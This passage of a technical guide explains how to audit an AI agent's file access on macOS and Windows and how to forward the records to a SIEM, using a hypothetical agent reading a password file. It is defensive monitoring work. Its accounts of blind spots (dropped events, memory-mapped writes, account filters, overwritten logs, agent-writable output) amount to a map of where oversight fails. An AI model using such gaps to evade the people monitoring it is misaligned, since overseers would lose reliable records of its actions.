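The subject token does not include the parent process ID, so to trace `cat` back to the agent, the analyst needs process-creation records, which belong to the class `pc`. The file's attributes and path are in separate tokens because, as Apple explains, a file can have no path name, one path name or many. A record without a path can still identify the file by its inode number and file system.

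An analyst can detect some losses from the audit trails. Each trail begins and ends with a file token that contains the time and the trail's name, so a missing trail leaves a gap between two others. An optional token adds a sequence number to each record. Other omissions leave no trace. Apple admits in the manual's list of bugs that some system calls generate no audit record, or one with incomplete arguments.

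### Deprecated, disabled and due for removal

Apple deprecated BSM auditing in macOS 11 and disabled it in macOS 14. A notice in Apple's *AUDITD(8)* (2008) says that it "WILL BE REMOVED in a future version of macOS" and directs developers to Endpoint Security. The same notice explains how to turn auditing back on, which takes these commands:

```
sudo cp /etc/security/audit_control.example /etc/security/audit_control
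sudo launchctl enable system/com.apple.auditd
sudo reboot
```

US defence rules still depended on auditd for macOS 26. The US Defense Information Systems Agency's *Apple macOS 26 (Tahoe) Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026) reached its third release in July 2026. According to STIG A View's copy, the check for one of the guide's rules looks for the auditd service, the `audit_control` file and confirmation from `audit -c` that auditing is running.

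The evidence that auditd still works on macOS 27, called Golden Gate, is indirect and inconclusive. Apple released this version on 14 September 2026, according to The Eclectic Light Company (2026), and MacRumors' *Apple to Unveil macOS 27 Next Month With These New Features* (2026) carries a later notice of version 27.2. The Eclectic Light Company's *Deprecations and removals from Golden Gate* (2026), based on Apple's notes on the second test version, doesn't mention auditing among the features Apple was dropping. NIST's *mSCP 2.0*, a library of security rules from the US standards institute, covers macOS 27 and has a folder of audit rules, but that folder also serves older versions. An administrator can check whether auditd works on a test machine by looking for `audit_control.example`, following Apple's steps and running `sudo audit -c`.

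### How Endpoint Security works

Apple introduced Endpoint Security in macOS 10.15. Security companies had been writing kernel extensions, which add code to the kernel, and Endpoint Security let them use ordinary programs instead. Apple's 2022 talk *What's new in Endpoint Security* presents it as a replacement for OpenBSM and two older kernel interfaces. Stone (2021), an Apple employee, also confirmed on a mailing list that Apple intended Endpoint Security to replace BSM (*Future of Apple's BSM auditing?*).

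A program that uses Endpoint Security, called a client, registers with the system, subscribes to types of event and receives a message about each event. Apple's *Endpoint Security* distinguishes between authorising pending events and receiving notifications of events that have already occurred. When an event needs authorisation, the system delays the action until the client allows or denies it. According to Elastic, the actions that a client can block in this way include opening, renaming and linking a file and starting a program.

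Notifications are enough for an audit, and they carry less risk than authorisation events because a client that only receives notifications cannot stall the system. In *FSEvents vs Endpoint Security Framework for a macOS file-operation audit product*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, Apple support engineer Kevin Elliott warns that mistakes or delays in handling authorisation events can be "absolutely catastrophic".

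Apple's *Event Types* lists dozens of events, of which these are the most useful for an agent's file activity:

| Event | What happened |
|---|---|
| open | A process opened a file; flags show whether for reading or writing |
| create | A process created a file |
| write, truncate | A process wrote data to a file or changed its length |
| close | A process closed a file; a field called `modified` shows whether the file had changed |
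| rename, unlink | A process renamed, moved or deleted a file |
| clone, copyfile | A process duplicated a file through one of two system calls |
| setmode, setowner, setacl, setextattr | A process changed permissions, owner, access list or an extended attribute |

For credentials.env, a client would receive an open event with read flags. For config.yaml, it could receive an open, one or more writes and a close with `modified` set, followed by a setmode event when the deployment script changed the permissions. Each message also describes the process, including its account, program path, code signature and parent process number. The BSM subject token doesn't include the parent's number.

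The client can also select by path. Endpoint Security lets a client mute events, which means telling the system not to send them, and since macOS 13 it can mute by the file's path or invert the muting so that it receives only the listed paths. Following the example in Apple's talk, these calls would select the shop's folder:

```
es_invert_muting(client, ES_MUTE_INVERSION_TYPE_TARGET_PATH)
es_unmute_all_target_paths(client)
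es_mute_path(client, "/Users/Shared/shop", ES_MUTE_PATH_TYPE_TARGET_PREFIX)
```

Despite its name, `es_mute_path` here adds a folder to the selection, because the first call has reversed the logic.

### Reads, writes and copies

Apple's list of Endpoint Security events has none for reading a file's data. It has events for listing a folder, reading the target of a symbolic link and reading an extended attribute, but the open event is the nearest evidence that a process read a file's ordinary contents, as on Linux.

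Endpoint Security has a separate event for writes, but a developer posting under Apple's *Endpoint Security* forum tag found that the event doesn't show what changed and gives the file size from before the write. The developer's program also received some close events before the matching open events, so a program that assumes the order open, write, close can get a file's history wrong.

A process can map a file into its memory and then change the file by changing that memory, which produces no write event because the process never calls write. Elliott points out that the process can also share this memory with another process, after which there is no real way to track what each one does to the file. The open and mapping events still show which process first gained access.

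Copying is harder to recognise because, as Elliott notes, it is not a single operation. A program may clone the old file, which produces a clone event on Apple's APFS file system, or it may open the old file, create a new one and write the contents into it, in which case the analyst has to infer the copy from separate events. The file system treats a move and a rename as the same operation. Apple also recommends that programs save a document by writing a new file and swapping it with the old one, so an agent's edit to config.yaml could appear as a rename with no write to a file of that name.

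### Entitlement and user approval

An Endpoint Security client needs an entitlement, a permission that Apple grants to the developer and that the developer includes in the program's code signature. The client must also run as root and have Full Disk Access, a privacy setting that lets a program read files throughout the Mac. The user can grant this access, or an organisation can grant it remotely through mobile device management (MDM), the system it uses to configure its Macs.

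osquery, an open-source tool that presents a computer's activity as database tables, can collect process starts through Endpoint Security if it has Full Disk Access. Without that access, it runs normally and shows no permission prompt, but the process table stays empty. Someone who searched the table for an agent's commands could conclude that the agent had done nothing. An administrator can check for this problem by starting a known program and looking for its row in the table. The check should be repeated after major updates, since The Eclectic Light Company reported in November 2026 that a test version of macOS 27.3 changed the Full Disk Access settings.

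Most products install their client as a system extension, a program that macOS manages and protects. Apple's *EndpointSecurity(7)* (2018) describes two settings that close gaps in the record. The first delays third-party programs at startup until the client has subscribed to events, so an agent that starts with the Mac cannot run unobserved. The second postpones client updates until the next restart. Without it, macOS stops the old version before starting the new one, and events in between go unrecorded.

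### Sequence numbers and dropped events

If a client handles messages too slowly, the kernel drops some. The client can detect the loss from each message's `seq_num` field. The system keeps a separate count for each client and event type, and adds one for every event, including those it drops. For example, if a client receives open events numbered 880, 881 and 890, the kernel dropped the eight open events numbered 882 to 889.

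An Endpoint Security client can tell from the sequence numbers which type of event it missed and between which two messages, whereas the `lost` counter on Linux shows only that some records were lost. If only renames are missing, the record of opens from the same minute is still complete. But the analyst will learn of a gap only if the client reports it or stores the sequence numbers. The numbers also don't cover time when the client wasn't running.

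Elliott regards any dropped event as a design fault in the client. He argues that the system can deliver messages quickly, so a client falls behind because it processes them too slowly. He advises doing no slow work on the queue that receives messages and, if necessary, dividing event types between several clients. He guesses that a Mac normally makes between 100 and 1,000 open calls a second and that a hostile process could produce more than 10,000. An agent's search of a large project may also far exceed the normal rate, so ordinary office use is a poor test of a client.

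Many security products reduce this load by approving a program's first open of a file and letting the system cache the approval, so later opens of the same file no longer reach them. This works for blocking malware, but it leaves an audit with no record of repeated access. Since macOS 12, the system has also muted some event types for a few programs by default to prevent hangs.

### eslogger

macOS has included a ready-made client, the command `eslogger`, since version 13. It already has Apple's entitlement but still needs root and Full Disk Access. An analyst can run it in a terminal and filter its JSON output with the program jq:

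```
sudo eslogger open | jq -r 'select(.event.open.file.path
  | startswith("/Users/Shared/shop/"))
  | "\(.process.audit_token.pid) \(.process.executable.path) \(.event.open.file.path)"'
```

When the agent prints the password file, this would show:

```
4181 /bin/cat /Users/Shared/shop/credentials.env
```

`eslogger` supports every notification event but no authorisation events. It is useful for testing, for instance to find out which events an agent's editing tool produces before an organisation buys or configures a product. It is much less suitable as a permanent log. Apple's *eslogger(1)* warns that the output may change from release to release and that the command lacks the integrity protection of a system extension. An agent running under a developer's account can alter any output she saves to a file in her home folder. The option to write to the system log truncates messages above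 32 kilobytes.

### FSEvents

A third facility, FSEvents, reports that something in a folder has changed. Apple designed it for programs such as the backup tool Time Machine, which has to find changed files regardless of who changed them. FSEvents does not identify the responsible process or report reads. It therefore cannot distinguish an agent's edit from a developer's, even if the two use separate accounts, and would report nothing when cat prints credentials.env.

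It does detect changes that Endpoint Security misses, which is why Elliott considers it a useful supplement. Because it looks at what changed on the disk, it includes changes made through mapped memory and can reveal that someone changed an external disk on another computer. In the same discussion, a developer reported inconsistent flags for copies and saves, and frequent instructions to rescan folders on external disks where nothing had changed.

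Administrators should check which facility a monitoring tool uses. On macOS, osquery's `file_events` table draws on FSEvents, so its rows can show that config.yaml changed but not which program changed it.

### The CIS guidance and Apple's advice

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit, publishes security settings that many companies follow and auditors check. Its guidance for macOS 14, in Tenable's *3.1 Ensure Security Auditing Is Enabled*, tells administrators to turn auditd back on. CIS acknowledges that Apple recommends Endpoint Security, but objects that the programs using it are third-party products. Until Apple removes auditd, CIS considers it the best way to collect logs and "the only one that is part of the OS". Organisations that follow this guidance can keep an audit trail on every Mac without having to choose, buy and trust another company's software.

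Apple's argument for moving to Endpoint Security is that it provides more information. In macOS 13, Apple added Endpoint Security events for logins and authentication, the main reason many clients still needed OpenBSM, and it says these events contain much more detail than their BSM equivalents. *Reverse Engineering macOS 26.4's Undocumented Network Events* (Wardle, 2026) notes that new macOS releases continue to add events. A company that builds its monitoring on auditd will have to replace it, perhaps at short notice, when Apple removes the daemon.

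The CIS statement does not account for `eslogger`, which was already part of macOS 13. But Apple's warnings about that command support the statement's practical point, because macOS includes no other client that an organisation could use for long-term general logging. The objection to third-party software is weaker where an organisation can accept a free tool such as osquery. However, osquery supports OpenBSM only up to macOS 10.15, so it cannot read a re-enabled audit trail on later versions.

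Turning on auditd doesn't by itself record an agent's file activity. Apple's default `flags` line has long selected only logins and authentication, so a Mac can pass the CIS check without recording any file access. If a company has to satisfy an auditor and also wants to follow its agents, it makes sense to run auditd where the rules require it and use an Endpoint Security client for the agents' files. The supplier should be able to say which file events the client stores, which paths it mutes, whether it omits repeated opens, and whether it reports gaps in the sequence numbers to the SIEM. Agents in Linux containers need separate auditing, because on a Mac those containers run inside a virtual machine with its own kernel.

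## Windows: object-access auditing

Windows records file access in its Security log, the event log reserved for audit events. Microsoft calls this object-access auditing because it also covers other protected objects, such as the registry keys that hold system settings. The settings that select a file for auditing are normally attached to the file or its folder, whereas on Linux a central rule specifies the path. This description covers ordinary Windows machines, not Windows containers.

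### The audit policy and the SACL

Two settings must both be on before Windows records access to a file. One is the Audit File System policy, which enables file auditing for the whole machine. An administrator can set it through Group Policy, which manages settings on many Windows machines, or with the program auditpol. This command extends one from Windows OS Hub to cover failed attempts:

```
auditpol /set /subcategory:"File System" /success:enable /failure:enable
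```

The other setting is a matching entry in the file's system access control list (SACL). According to Microsoft's *Audit File System*, Windows produces an event only if both the account and the type of access match the entry. The SACLs that come with Windows produce no file events. If an administrator only turns on the policy, Windows will list file auditing as enabled but log nothing about the agent's files. The administrator can detect this problem by opening a test file under the agent's account and checking the log for the event.

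Windows also has an older policy, Audit Object Access, which enables auditing for every type of object at once. *Windows audit* (2026), by IS Decisions, which sells file-auditing software, explains that the newer policies take precedence when both are configured. An administrator should use either the older policy or the newer ones, not both.

### Setting an entry for the agent account

An audit entry specifies an account or group, a set of access rights, and whether to record successes, failures or both. It also determines which files and subfolders inherit it. Suppose that web-03 from the invented example runs Windows and that the shop's files are in C:\Shop. An entry for the agent could look like this in the text format that Windows uses for security settings:

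```
(AU;OICISAFA;0xd0157;;;S-1-5-21-1111111111-2222222222-3333333333-1007)
```

`AU` marks an audit entry. In the next group of letters, `OI` makes files inherit the entry, `CI` makes subfolders inherit it, `SA` records successes, and `FA` records failures. The hexadecimal number specifies the access rights, and the last part is the agent account's security identifier (SID). An entry can also include `NP`, which stops inheritance after one level, and `IO`, which exempts the folder itself.

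AWS's *Setting file and folder auditing controls*, written for Amazon's Windows file servers, shows how to set an entry in PowerShell, the Windows command language. Adapted to the example, the commands are:

```
$path = "C:\Shop"
$acl  = Get-Acl -Path $path -Audit
$rights = "ReadData, WriteData, AppendData, WriteExtendedAttributes, " +
  "WriteAttributes, Delete, DeleteSubdirectoriesAndFiles, " +
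  "ChangePermissions, TakeOwnership"
$rule = New-Object System.Security.AccessControl.FileSystemAuditRule(
  "WEB-03\agent-deploy", $rights,
  "ContainerInherit, ObjectInherit", "None", "Success, Failure")
$acl.AddAuditRule($rule)
Set-Acl -Path $path -AclObject $acl
```

The `-Audit` option loads the existing SACL. Without it, saving the new entry could erase entries that are already there.

These commands need SeSecurityPrivilege, which administrators have. According to Microsoft, an account with this privilege can also view and clear the Security log, so the agent's account should not have it.

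### Reading the access mask

Windows stores a set of access rights as one number, the access mask, in which each right is a separate bit. Events also list the rights as codes, which the Event Viewer program translates into words. These are the rights in the agent's entry, with values from Microsoft's *4663(S): An attempt was made to access an object*:

| Right | Value | Code | Meaning for a file | Meaning for a folder |
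|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReadData | 0x1 | %%4416 | Read its data | List its contents |
| WriteData | 0x2 | %%4417 | Write data | Create a file in it |
| AppendData | 0x4 | %%4418 | Add data at the end | Create a subfolder |
| WriteEA | 0x10 | %%4420 | Write extended attributes | Same |
| DeleteChild | 0x40 | %%4422 | – | Delete the folder and its files |
| WriteAttributes | 0x100 | %%4424 | Change attributes, such as read-only | Same |
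| DELETE | 0x10000 | %%1537 | Delete it | Same |
| WRITE_DAC | 0x40000 | %%1539 | Change its permissions | Same |
| WRITE_OWNER | 0x80000 | %%1540 | Change its owner | Same |

These values add up to the 0xd0157 in the entry. An analyst decodes a mask by splitting it into these values. For example, Microsoft's sample event for a write has the mask 0x6, which is 0x2 (write data) plus 0x4 (append data), so Notepad did both.

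Microsoft recommends monitoring all the rights in this table except ReadData. In *Global Object Access Auditing is Magic*, on Microsoft's site, Ned Pyle also doubts that auditing reads is useful. For an agent on a server with passwords, however, leaving out reads would omit the access to credentials.env. If the volume of events is too high, an administrator can audit reads only on the sensitive files and changes everywhere else.

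### From opening a file to closing it

A program gets access to a file by asking for a handle with particular rights. Windows checks the request against the file's permissions and then checks the result against the SACL. The handle and its later use can produce these events:

| Event | When Windows records it | Can it be a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| 4656 | A program asks for a handle | Yes |
| 4663 | A program uses a right on an open handle | No |
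| 4660 | A program deletes the file | No |
| 4670 | A program changes the file's permissions | No |
| 4658 | A program closes the handle | No |

When an agent's editing tool asks to open config.yaml for rewriting and Windows grants the request, event 4656 lists the rights the tool received, which may be more than it uses. Event 4663 follows when the tool first writes. According to Microsoft's *Quick Overview of Object Access Auditing in Windows*, a program that writes a hundred times through one handle produces only one write event. If it then reads through the same handle, Windows adds an event for reading. Windows logs event 4658 when the tool closes the file, so an analyst can work out how long it was open. The analyst can match these events by handle ID and process ID, but also has to check their times because Windows reuses handle numbers.

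When Windows refuses a request, the access mask in event 4656 covers every right the program asked for, so the mask alone can make the refusal look much broader than it was. In Microsoft's sample, Notepad asks for nine rights to a text file, with the mask 0x12019f, but the Access Reasons field shows an access control entry that denies the account only one of them, the right to append data.

Sources disagree about whether event 4656 requires a separate policy, Audit Handle Manipulation. Microsoft's current policy page states that only event 4658 depends on it. IS Decisions, however, lists the policy as necessary for handle-open events, which its product uses to detect unsuccessful attempts. *How are object access events generated?*, an older Microsoft explanation, supports this view. It explains that Microsoft made the open and close events harder to turn on in Windows Vista, so that by default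 administrators see only the use of a right. A user on the Microsoft Tech Community forum who had enabled only Audit File System also found only event 4663 after creating and deleting a folder.

Event 4663 never records a failed attempt, so if Windows isn't recording event 4656, an agent that tries and fails to open credentials.env will leave no file event. Microsoft's *Audit Handle Manipulation* classes the extra policy's event volume as high and advises against enabling the policy unless the administrator knows exactly what to look for. The best test is to have the agent's account try to open a file it isn't allowed to read. If no failure event appears, the administrator can enable the policy and repeat the test.

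An analyst can find out which file an agent deleted by matching events 4660 and 4663 by handle ID. Microsoft's *4660(S): An object was deleted* explains that Windows records event 4660 only for real deletions but leaves out the file's name. Event 4663 with the DELETE right includes the name, but it also occurs when a program renames a file.

Event 4670 is the only one of the five that shows the state of something before and after a change. If the agent's deployment script runs the program icacls to let everyone modify config.yaml, the event could contain these fields, with SIDs shortened:

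```
OldSd  D:AI(A;ID;FA;;;BA)(A;ID;FA;;;S-1-5-21-...-1007)
NewSd  D:AI(A;;0x1301bf;;;WD)(A;ID;FA;;;BA)(A;ID;FA;;;S-1-5-21-...-1007)
```

The new entry gives Everyone (`WD`) full access (`FA`) to the file, including the rights to read, change and delete it. In an audit entry's flags, `FA` means failure. According to Microsoft's *4670(S): Permissions on an object were changed*, this event appears only if the SACL covers changes of permission or owner. Microsoft also lists it under the Audit Authorization Policy Change policy, which is worth checking if the event is missing.

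Changing the SACL produces event 4907, not event 4670. EventTracker's *Event ID* shows that event 4907 includes the account, the process and the new audit settings. With an alert on this event for C:\Shop, the security team would learn that someone had changed what Windows records there.

### The event for credentials.env

Suppose that the agent prints the password file with `type`, a command built into the Windows shell. The main fields of the resulting event 4663 might be:

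```
SubjectUserSid     S-1-5-21-1111111111-2222222222-3333333333-1007
SubjectUserName    agent-deploy
SubjectDomainName  WEB-03
SubjectLogonId     0x5a3c1
ObjectType         File
ObjectName         C:\Shop\credentials.env
HandleId           0x1bc
AccessList         %%4416
AccessMask         0x1
ProcessId          0x1054
ProcessName        C:\Windows\System32\cmd.exe
```

The subject fields identify the account. For a local account, the domain field contains the computer's name. Windows never reassigns a SID, so the SID is a better search term than the account name, which an administrator could later give to a new account.

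The logon ID identifies the login session. It appears in event 4624, which Windows records when the session begins, and in the session's other events. If the agent has its own session, the analyst can use the ID to collect the agent's logged activity. If an engineer starts the agent in her own session, the agent shares her logon ID.

`ObjectName` contains the full path, so the analyst does not have to assemble it from several records as on Linux. The mask 0x1 indicates that the process read data, but not how much or which part. The process recorded here is the shell, because `type` runs inside it, whereas on Linux it was the separate program `cat`. Thousands of other file reads could have the same process name as this one.

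### Tracing the process with event 4688

Event 4663 does not identify the parent process. Event 4688, which Windows records when a process starts, does. It needs its own policy, and Microsoft's *4688(S): A new process has been created* notes that the command line is empty by default. This command, adapted from Elastic's *Audit process creation and command line*, turns on the policy for successful process starts:

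```
auditpol /set /subcategory:"Process Creation" /success:enable
```

To add the command line, the administrator sets the registry value `ProcessCreationIncludeCmdLine_Enabled` to 1 or turns on the equivalent Group Policy setting, "Include command line in process creation events".

The matching event for the shell might contain:

```
SubjectUserName    agent-deploy
SubjectLogonId     0x5a3c1
NewProcessId       0x1054
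NewProcessName     C:\Windows\System32\cmd.exe
ProcessId          0xdac
ParentProcessName  C:\Program Files\Agent\agent.exe
CommandLine        cmd.exe /c type credentials.env
```

In event 4663, `ProcessId` identifies the process that used the file. In event 4688, it identifies the parent process, while `NewProcessId` identifies the process that started. The analyst therefore looks for the latest event 4688 on the same machine whose `NewProcessId` is 0x1054. That process's parent is the agent program, so the trace ends there. If the chain were longer, she would repeat the search with 0xdac.

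The command line shows that the shell was run to print the file. It can also contain passwords passed as arguments, so an organisation that records command lines has to restrict who can read the log.

To reduce volume, an administrator can limit process events to one account. Microsoft's *auditpol set* has an example of such a per-user policy. For the agent it could be:

```
auditpol /set /user:agent-deploy /subcategory:"Process Creation" /include /success:enable
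```

This is likely to leave out the start of the agent program itself if another account launched it.

Event 4688 can also connect a person to an agent account. When a process starts another under a different login, the event contains both a creator subject and a target subject. With OpenAI's separate accounts for Codex, the creator could be the developer and the target could be the Codex account. An investigator could then use the target's logon ID to find the file events. But if a Windows service starts the process for Codex, the creator may be the system account. In Microsoft's sample event, the creator is the system account even though the parent program is Explorer, the Windows file manager.

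### What different accounts leave in the subject fields

Agents that run in the background often use a service account, meaning an account for software rather than a person. It may be an ordinary account such as agent-deploy, one of the accounts built into Windows, or a managed service account, whose password Windows changes automatically. In a company with a domain called CONTOSO, the subject fields would be:

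| Account the agent runs under | Account name | Domain | Identifies the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary local account | agent-deploy | WEB-03 | Yes |
| Managed service account | svc-agent$ | CONTOSO | Yes, if nothing else uses it |
| Local System | WEB-03$ | CONTOSO | No, many Windows services use it |
| Local Service | LOCAL SERVICE | NT AUTHORITY | No, other services use it |
| The engineer's own account | Her user name | CONTOSO | No, her own work has the same name |

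Local System always has the SID S-1-5-18 and, in Microsoft's sample, the logon ID 0x3e7. The subject fields therefore do not distinguish an agent running under this account from other system services, and only its process name and ancestry identify it.

Microsoft's monitoring advice treats an account name without a dollar sign as a real user's, and an analyst might likewise exclude names with one to hide routine Windows activity. That filter would also hide every event from an agent running under a managed service account. Linux rules that exclude an unset audit login ID similarly miss background agents, but on Windows the events may still be in the log.

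Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes agents in the Windows preview as running under separate standard accounts. According to Microsoft, these agents can get access to six folders in the user's profile, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. Microsoft also states the principle that Windows should be able to verify an agent's actions with a "tamper-evident audit log". A separate account does not by itself produce file events, so an organisation that wants them in the Security log still needs the audit policy and SACL entries for those folders.

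### Global Object Access Auditing

An entry on C:\Shop does not cover files that an agent opens elsewhere. Global Object Access Auditing, which Microsoft added in Windows 7, applies one SACL to every file on the machine. Pyle explains that Windows adds the global entries in memory when a program opens a file and leaves the SACL stored with the file unchanged. Windows combines the global and stored entries, and an action that matches both produces only one event. Audit File System must still be on for Windows to log these events.

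This suits a dedicated agent account very well. Microsoft's *Global Object Access Auditing* mentions logging all of one user's activity as a use, for instance to find out which file is denying that user access. An administrator could do the same with a new agent to see which permissions it needs. For agent-deploy, the command could be:

```
auditpol /resourceSACL /set /type:File /user:WEB-03\agent-deploy /success /failure /access:0xd0156
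```

This mask has all the rights in the C:\Shop entry except ReadData, so it records changes anywhere on the machine. The C:\Shop entry still records reads there. Adding reads to the global entry would produce an event for nearly every library and settings file that the agent's programs load.

The example in Microsoft's *Auditpol resourceSACL* uses `/access:FRFW`, which selects reading and writing. The resulting mask, 0x12019f, does not include DELETE, DeleteChild or WRITE_DAC. If an administrator copied the example for an agent, the global SACL would not record the agent's deletions or the permission change to config.yaml.

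`auditpol /resourceSACL /type:File /view` shows global entries, which the usual command for listing audit policies, `auditpol /get /category:*`, does not. Pyle warns that `File` must be capitalized.

If the agent and the engineer share an account, global auditing would also record the engineer's own file activity everywhere on her computer, including personal documents. Audit entries on the project folders are more suitable in that case.

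### Expression-based audit policies

An audit entry can also include a condition. Microsoft's *Plan for File Access Auditing* describes policies, introduced with Windows Server 2012, whose conditions can use claims (facts about a user or computer, such as a department) and attributes that classify a file. Microsoft's example tracks reads and writes of high-impact files by employees without a high security clearance. An administrator can attach the condition to a folder or deploy it to many machines as a global entry.

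The help text for auditpol, which the web page *Windows* reproduces, contains this condition for files marked as highly sensitive:

```
(@Resource.Sensitivity == "High")
```

Such policies suit a company that already classifies its files and runs agents under domain accounts on many servers. The company could give each agent account a claim identifying it as an agent, and one policy would then record the agents' access to sensitive files wherever those files are. Claims are part of Dynamic Access Control, which takes considerable work to set up, and a local account like agent-deploy does not get them from the domain. For one server with a few agents, a folder entry or a global entry that names the account does the same job more simply.

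A condition on a file's classification also works only if the file is labelled correctly. If the agent copies a password into a new file that nobody has classified, the condition does not match. Event 4911 records changes to file attributes, so it can help explain why events for a file stopped.

### When one action produces several events

The number of events depends on how a program saves its work. Opening a text file in Notepad produces an open, a read and a close. Microsoft describes a much longer sequence for Word, which copies the document, creates temporary files and works on the copy. When the user saves, Word deletes the original, renames the copy and deletes the temporary files. An agent's editing tool that saves in a similar way would produce an event with the DELETE right for config.yaml, even though a file with that name would still be there afterwards.

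This way of saving can also remove an audit entry, because an entry set only on config.yaml disappears with the original file. The replacement inherits an entry only if the folder has one that files inherit, which is a good reason to set entries on folders.

Microsoft decided against logging a single event for what Word did. Word would have to write that event itself, and because Word runs under the user's account, the user could then write false events too. The same reasoning applies to a log that an agent writes itself.

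IS Decisions notes that Windows has no native events for copying or creating a file, so an analyst has to infer these actions from reads and writes. Explorer can also read files that nobody meant to open. If the compression program WinZip is installed, selecting a .zip file in a folder may make Explorer read its header. If an agent and a developer share an account, these reads appear under the same account name as the agent's own.

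When a file is accessed through a share, the server's audit log does not identify the process responsible. In a test posted on Microsoft Q&A's *Auditing object deletions*, a user deleted a file on a server from another computer. The server's event 4663 identified the account, but the process ID was 0x4, which belongs to Windows, and the process name was blank. Event 4660 did not appear. Another user reported in *Problems with folder auditing* (2021) that deleting a file on a share produced event 4659, which records a request for a handle with intent to delete. A search for an agent's deletions on a file server should therefore include events 4659, 4660 and 4663.

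To identify the program, the analyst needs the process records from the computer where the agent ran. Microsoft's *Audit File Share* describes a policy that records the address each request came from, which helps the analyst find that computer. File shares have no SACLs, so the policy applies to every share on the server and generates many events.

### When the Security log is full

When the Security log reaches its maximum size, Windows either overwrites the oldest events or stops recording new ones, depending on how an administrator has configured it. IS Decisions recommends overwriting, with a log of at least 250 MB, or 512 MB on a busy file server. With overwriting enabled, a forwarder or the built-in Windows Event Forwarding has to copy events to another machine before Windows overwrites them.

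Windows also has a CrashOnAuditFail option, which halts the machine when it cannot record an audit event. It corresponds to failure mode 2 on Linux and carries the same risk for a server like web-03.

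## Sending audit records to a SIEM

An audit record passes through several programs on its way from a machine to the SIEM. Each program can store records temporarily if the next one is slow or unreachable, but they differ in how much they can store and what they do when full. An administrator has to know the whole path to judge whether the SIEM's record of an agent's work is complete.

### Linux: auditd's plugins and remote logging

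The Linux audit daemon, auditd, can pass events to plugins as well as write them to its own log. According to Debian's *auditd-plugins(5)*, auditd starts every active plugin it finds in `/etc/audit/plugins.d` and sends events to each plugin's standard input.

Events wait for the plugins in a queue inside auditd, which has 2,000 places by default. Grubb (2021), in *Maximum Value for q_depth*, told a user with 90 places that they would hold only 20 to 30 events, presumably because each event consists of several records. The manuals disagree about what happens when the queue is full. Grubb's *auditd.conf(5)* (2025) explains that auditd loses the event it is trying to pass on. Debian's page explains that auditd stops taking records from the kernel, so the kernel's queue fills as well and the kernel starts to delay processes. An administrator can check auditd's side with this command and the kernel's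 side with `auditctl -s`:

```
auditctl --signal cont ; sleep 1 ; cat /run/audit/auditd.state
```

The plugin audisp-remote sends events to an auditd on another machine. In immediate mode, one of two modes described in Arch Linux's *audisp-remote.conf(5)*, it sends each event as soon as it arrives. If the network fails, it makes up to three attempts over at most five seconds. The manual gives two different defaults for what happens if those attempts fail. One sentence says the plugin logs a warning and discards the record, and another says it stops. The configuration file in CentOS's *audisp-remote* package selects immediate mode and tells the plugin to stop. A one-minute network fault could therefore stop the forwarding until someone notices. The events would still be in web-03's own log, but the administrator would need a script to send them later.

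In forward mode, the plugin writes records to a queue on disk before sending them, and keeps them there until it can connect. These settings would suit web-03:

```
remote_server = logs.example.com
port = 60
local_port = 61
transport = KRB5
mode = forward
format = managed
queue_depth = 50000
heartbeat_timeout = 60
network_failure_action = warn_once
```

With `warn_once`, a record that the plugin could not send stays in the queue, whereas `syslog` would remove it. `KRB5` turns on authentication and encryption through Kerberos, which the default clear-text connection lacks. The low `local_port` protects against false records from programs under the agent's ordinary account if the receiving auditd accepts only ports below 1024, because only privileged programs can send from those ports. However, a fixed port may delay reconnection after a restart.

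The receiving auditd stores the events in its log. It passes them to its plugins, which can forward them to a SIEM, only if the administrator sets `distribute_network = yes`.

By default, auditd does not add a machine name to its records, and it stores accounts as numbers. This makes records ambiguous when they are collected from several machines. For example, user ID 991 is agent-deploy on web-03 but could be a different account on another machine. ManKier's *audisp-remote* therefore advises setting `name_format` on the sending machine to add its name, and `log_format = enriched` to add user and group names before the records leave.

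### Linux: reading the log file or the audit socket

Instead of a plugin, an organisation can install a forwarder, such as Elastic's Filebeat, that reads auditd's log file. Filebeat keeps a registry of how far it has read and which events the receiver has acknowledged. If the network fails, it keeps trying to send events, and the log file serves as the buffer.

Elastic's *How Filebeat works* says that Filebeat delivers every event "at least once and with no data loss". Duplicates can occur because after a restart Filebeat resends whatever the receiver had not acknowledged. Preventing loss depends on the log file still being there. A reply in the forum thread *Does Filebeat take in logs missed when it is stopped?* warns that Filebeat misses events if the log is rotated (replaced by a new file) while Filebeat is stopped. Elastic's documentation on log rotation shows how to avoid this by including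 the older files in the path, as in `/var/log/audit/audit.log*`. The administrator also has to keep enough old files to cover the longest expected outage.

A collector can also bypass auditd and read events from the audit socket, through which the kernel delivers them. Elastic's *Auditd Module* describes how Auditbeat does this. In multicast mode, which needs Linux 3.16 or later, Auditbeat receives a copy of the events while auditd keeps running. In unicast mode, only one program can receive events, so the administrator has to stop auditd and loses the local log it writes.

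Auditbeat uses unicast if its configuration contains any audit rules, and it then deletes all existing rules before loading its own. Adding even one rule to that configuration would remove every agent rule already on web-03, so an administrator has to move all the rules into it at the same time.

By default, Auditbeat also sets the kernel's waiting time to zero. When the kernel's queue is full, the kernel then discards excess records at once instead of slowing the agent's search of a large folder. Auditbeat's default failure mode is silent, so the kernel doesn't print a message about the loss. To favour completeness over speed, the administrator can set `backpressure_strategy: none` and check that the kernel's waiting time is not zero.

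osquery uses the same socket on Linux and also conflicts with auditd. By default, it takes the connection back if another program claims it, so running both can interrupt both. Machines that run journald, the usual Linux system log, may send every event twice, because journald also reads audit messages. go-audit, an open-source replacement for auditd, gives the command that stops this:

```
sudo systemctl mask systemd-journald-audit.socket
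```

### Windows: Event Forwarding and installed forwarders

Windows Event Forwarding, which is built into Windows, sends selected events from each machine to a collector, which is another Windows server. A forwarder on the collector then passes them to the SIEM. Juniper, for instance, describes a program that reads the collector's forwarded events and sends them to Juniper's SIEM in syslog format.

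A subscription on the collector determines which events the machines send. Microsoft's *Use Windows Event Forwarding to help with intrusion detection* recommends a baseline subscription for all machines and a larger one for suspect machines. The baseline includes process starts, and the larger subscription adds process exits and PowerShell logging, but neither list includes access to local files. An organisation that adopts them unchanged could have perfect file auditing on web-03 and no file events in its SIEM. This query would add the missing ones:

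```
<QueryList>
  <Query Id="0" Path="Security">
    <Select Path="Security">
      *[System[(EventID=1102 or EventID=4656 or EventID=4658 or
        EventID=4660 or EventID=4663 or EventID=4670 or
        EventID=4688 or EventID=4907)]]
    </Select>
  </Query>
</QueryList>
```

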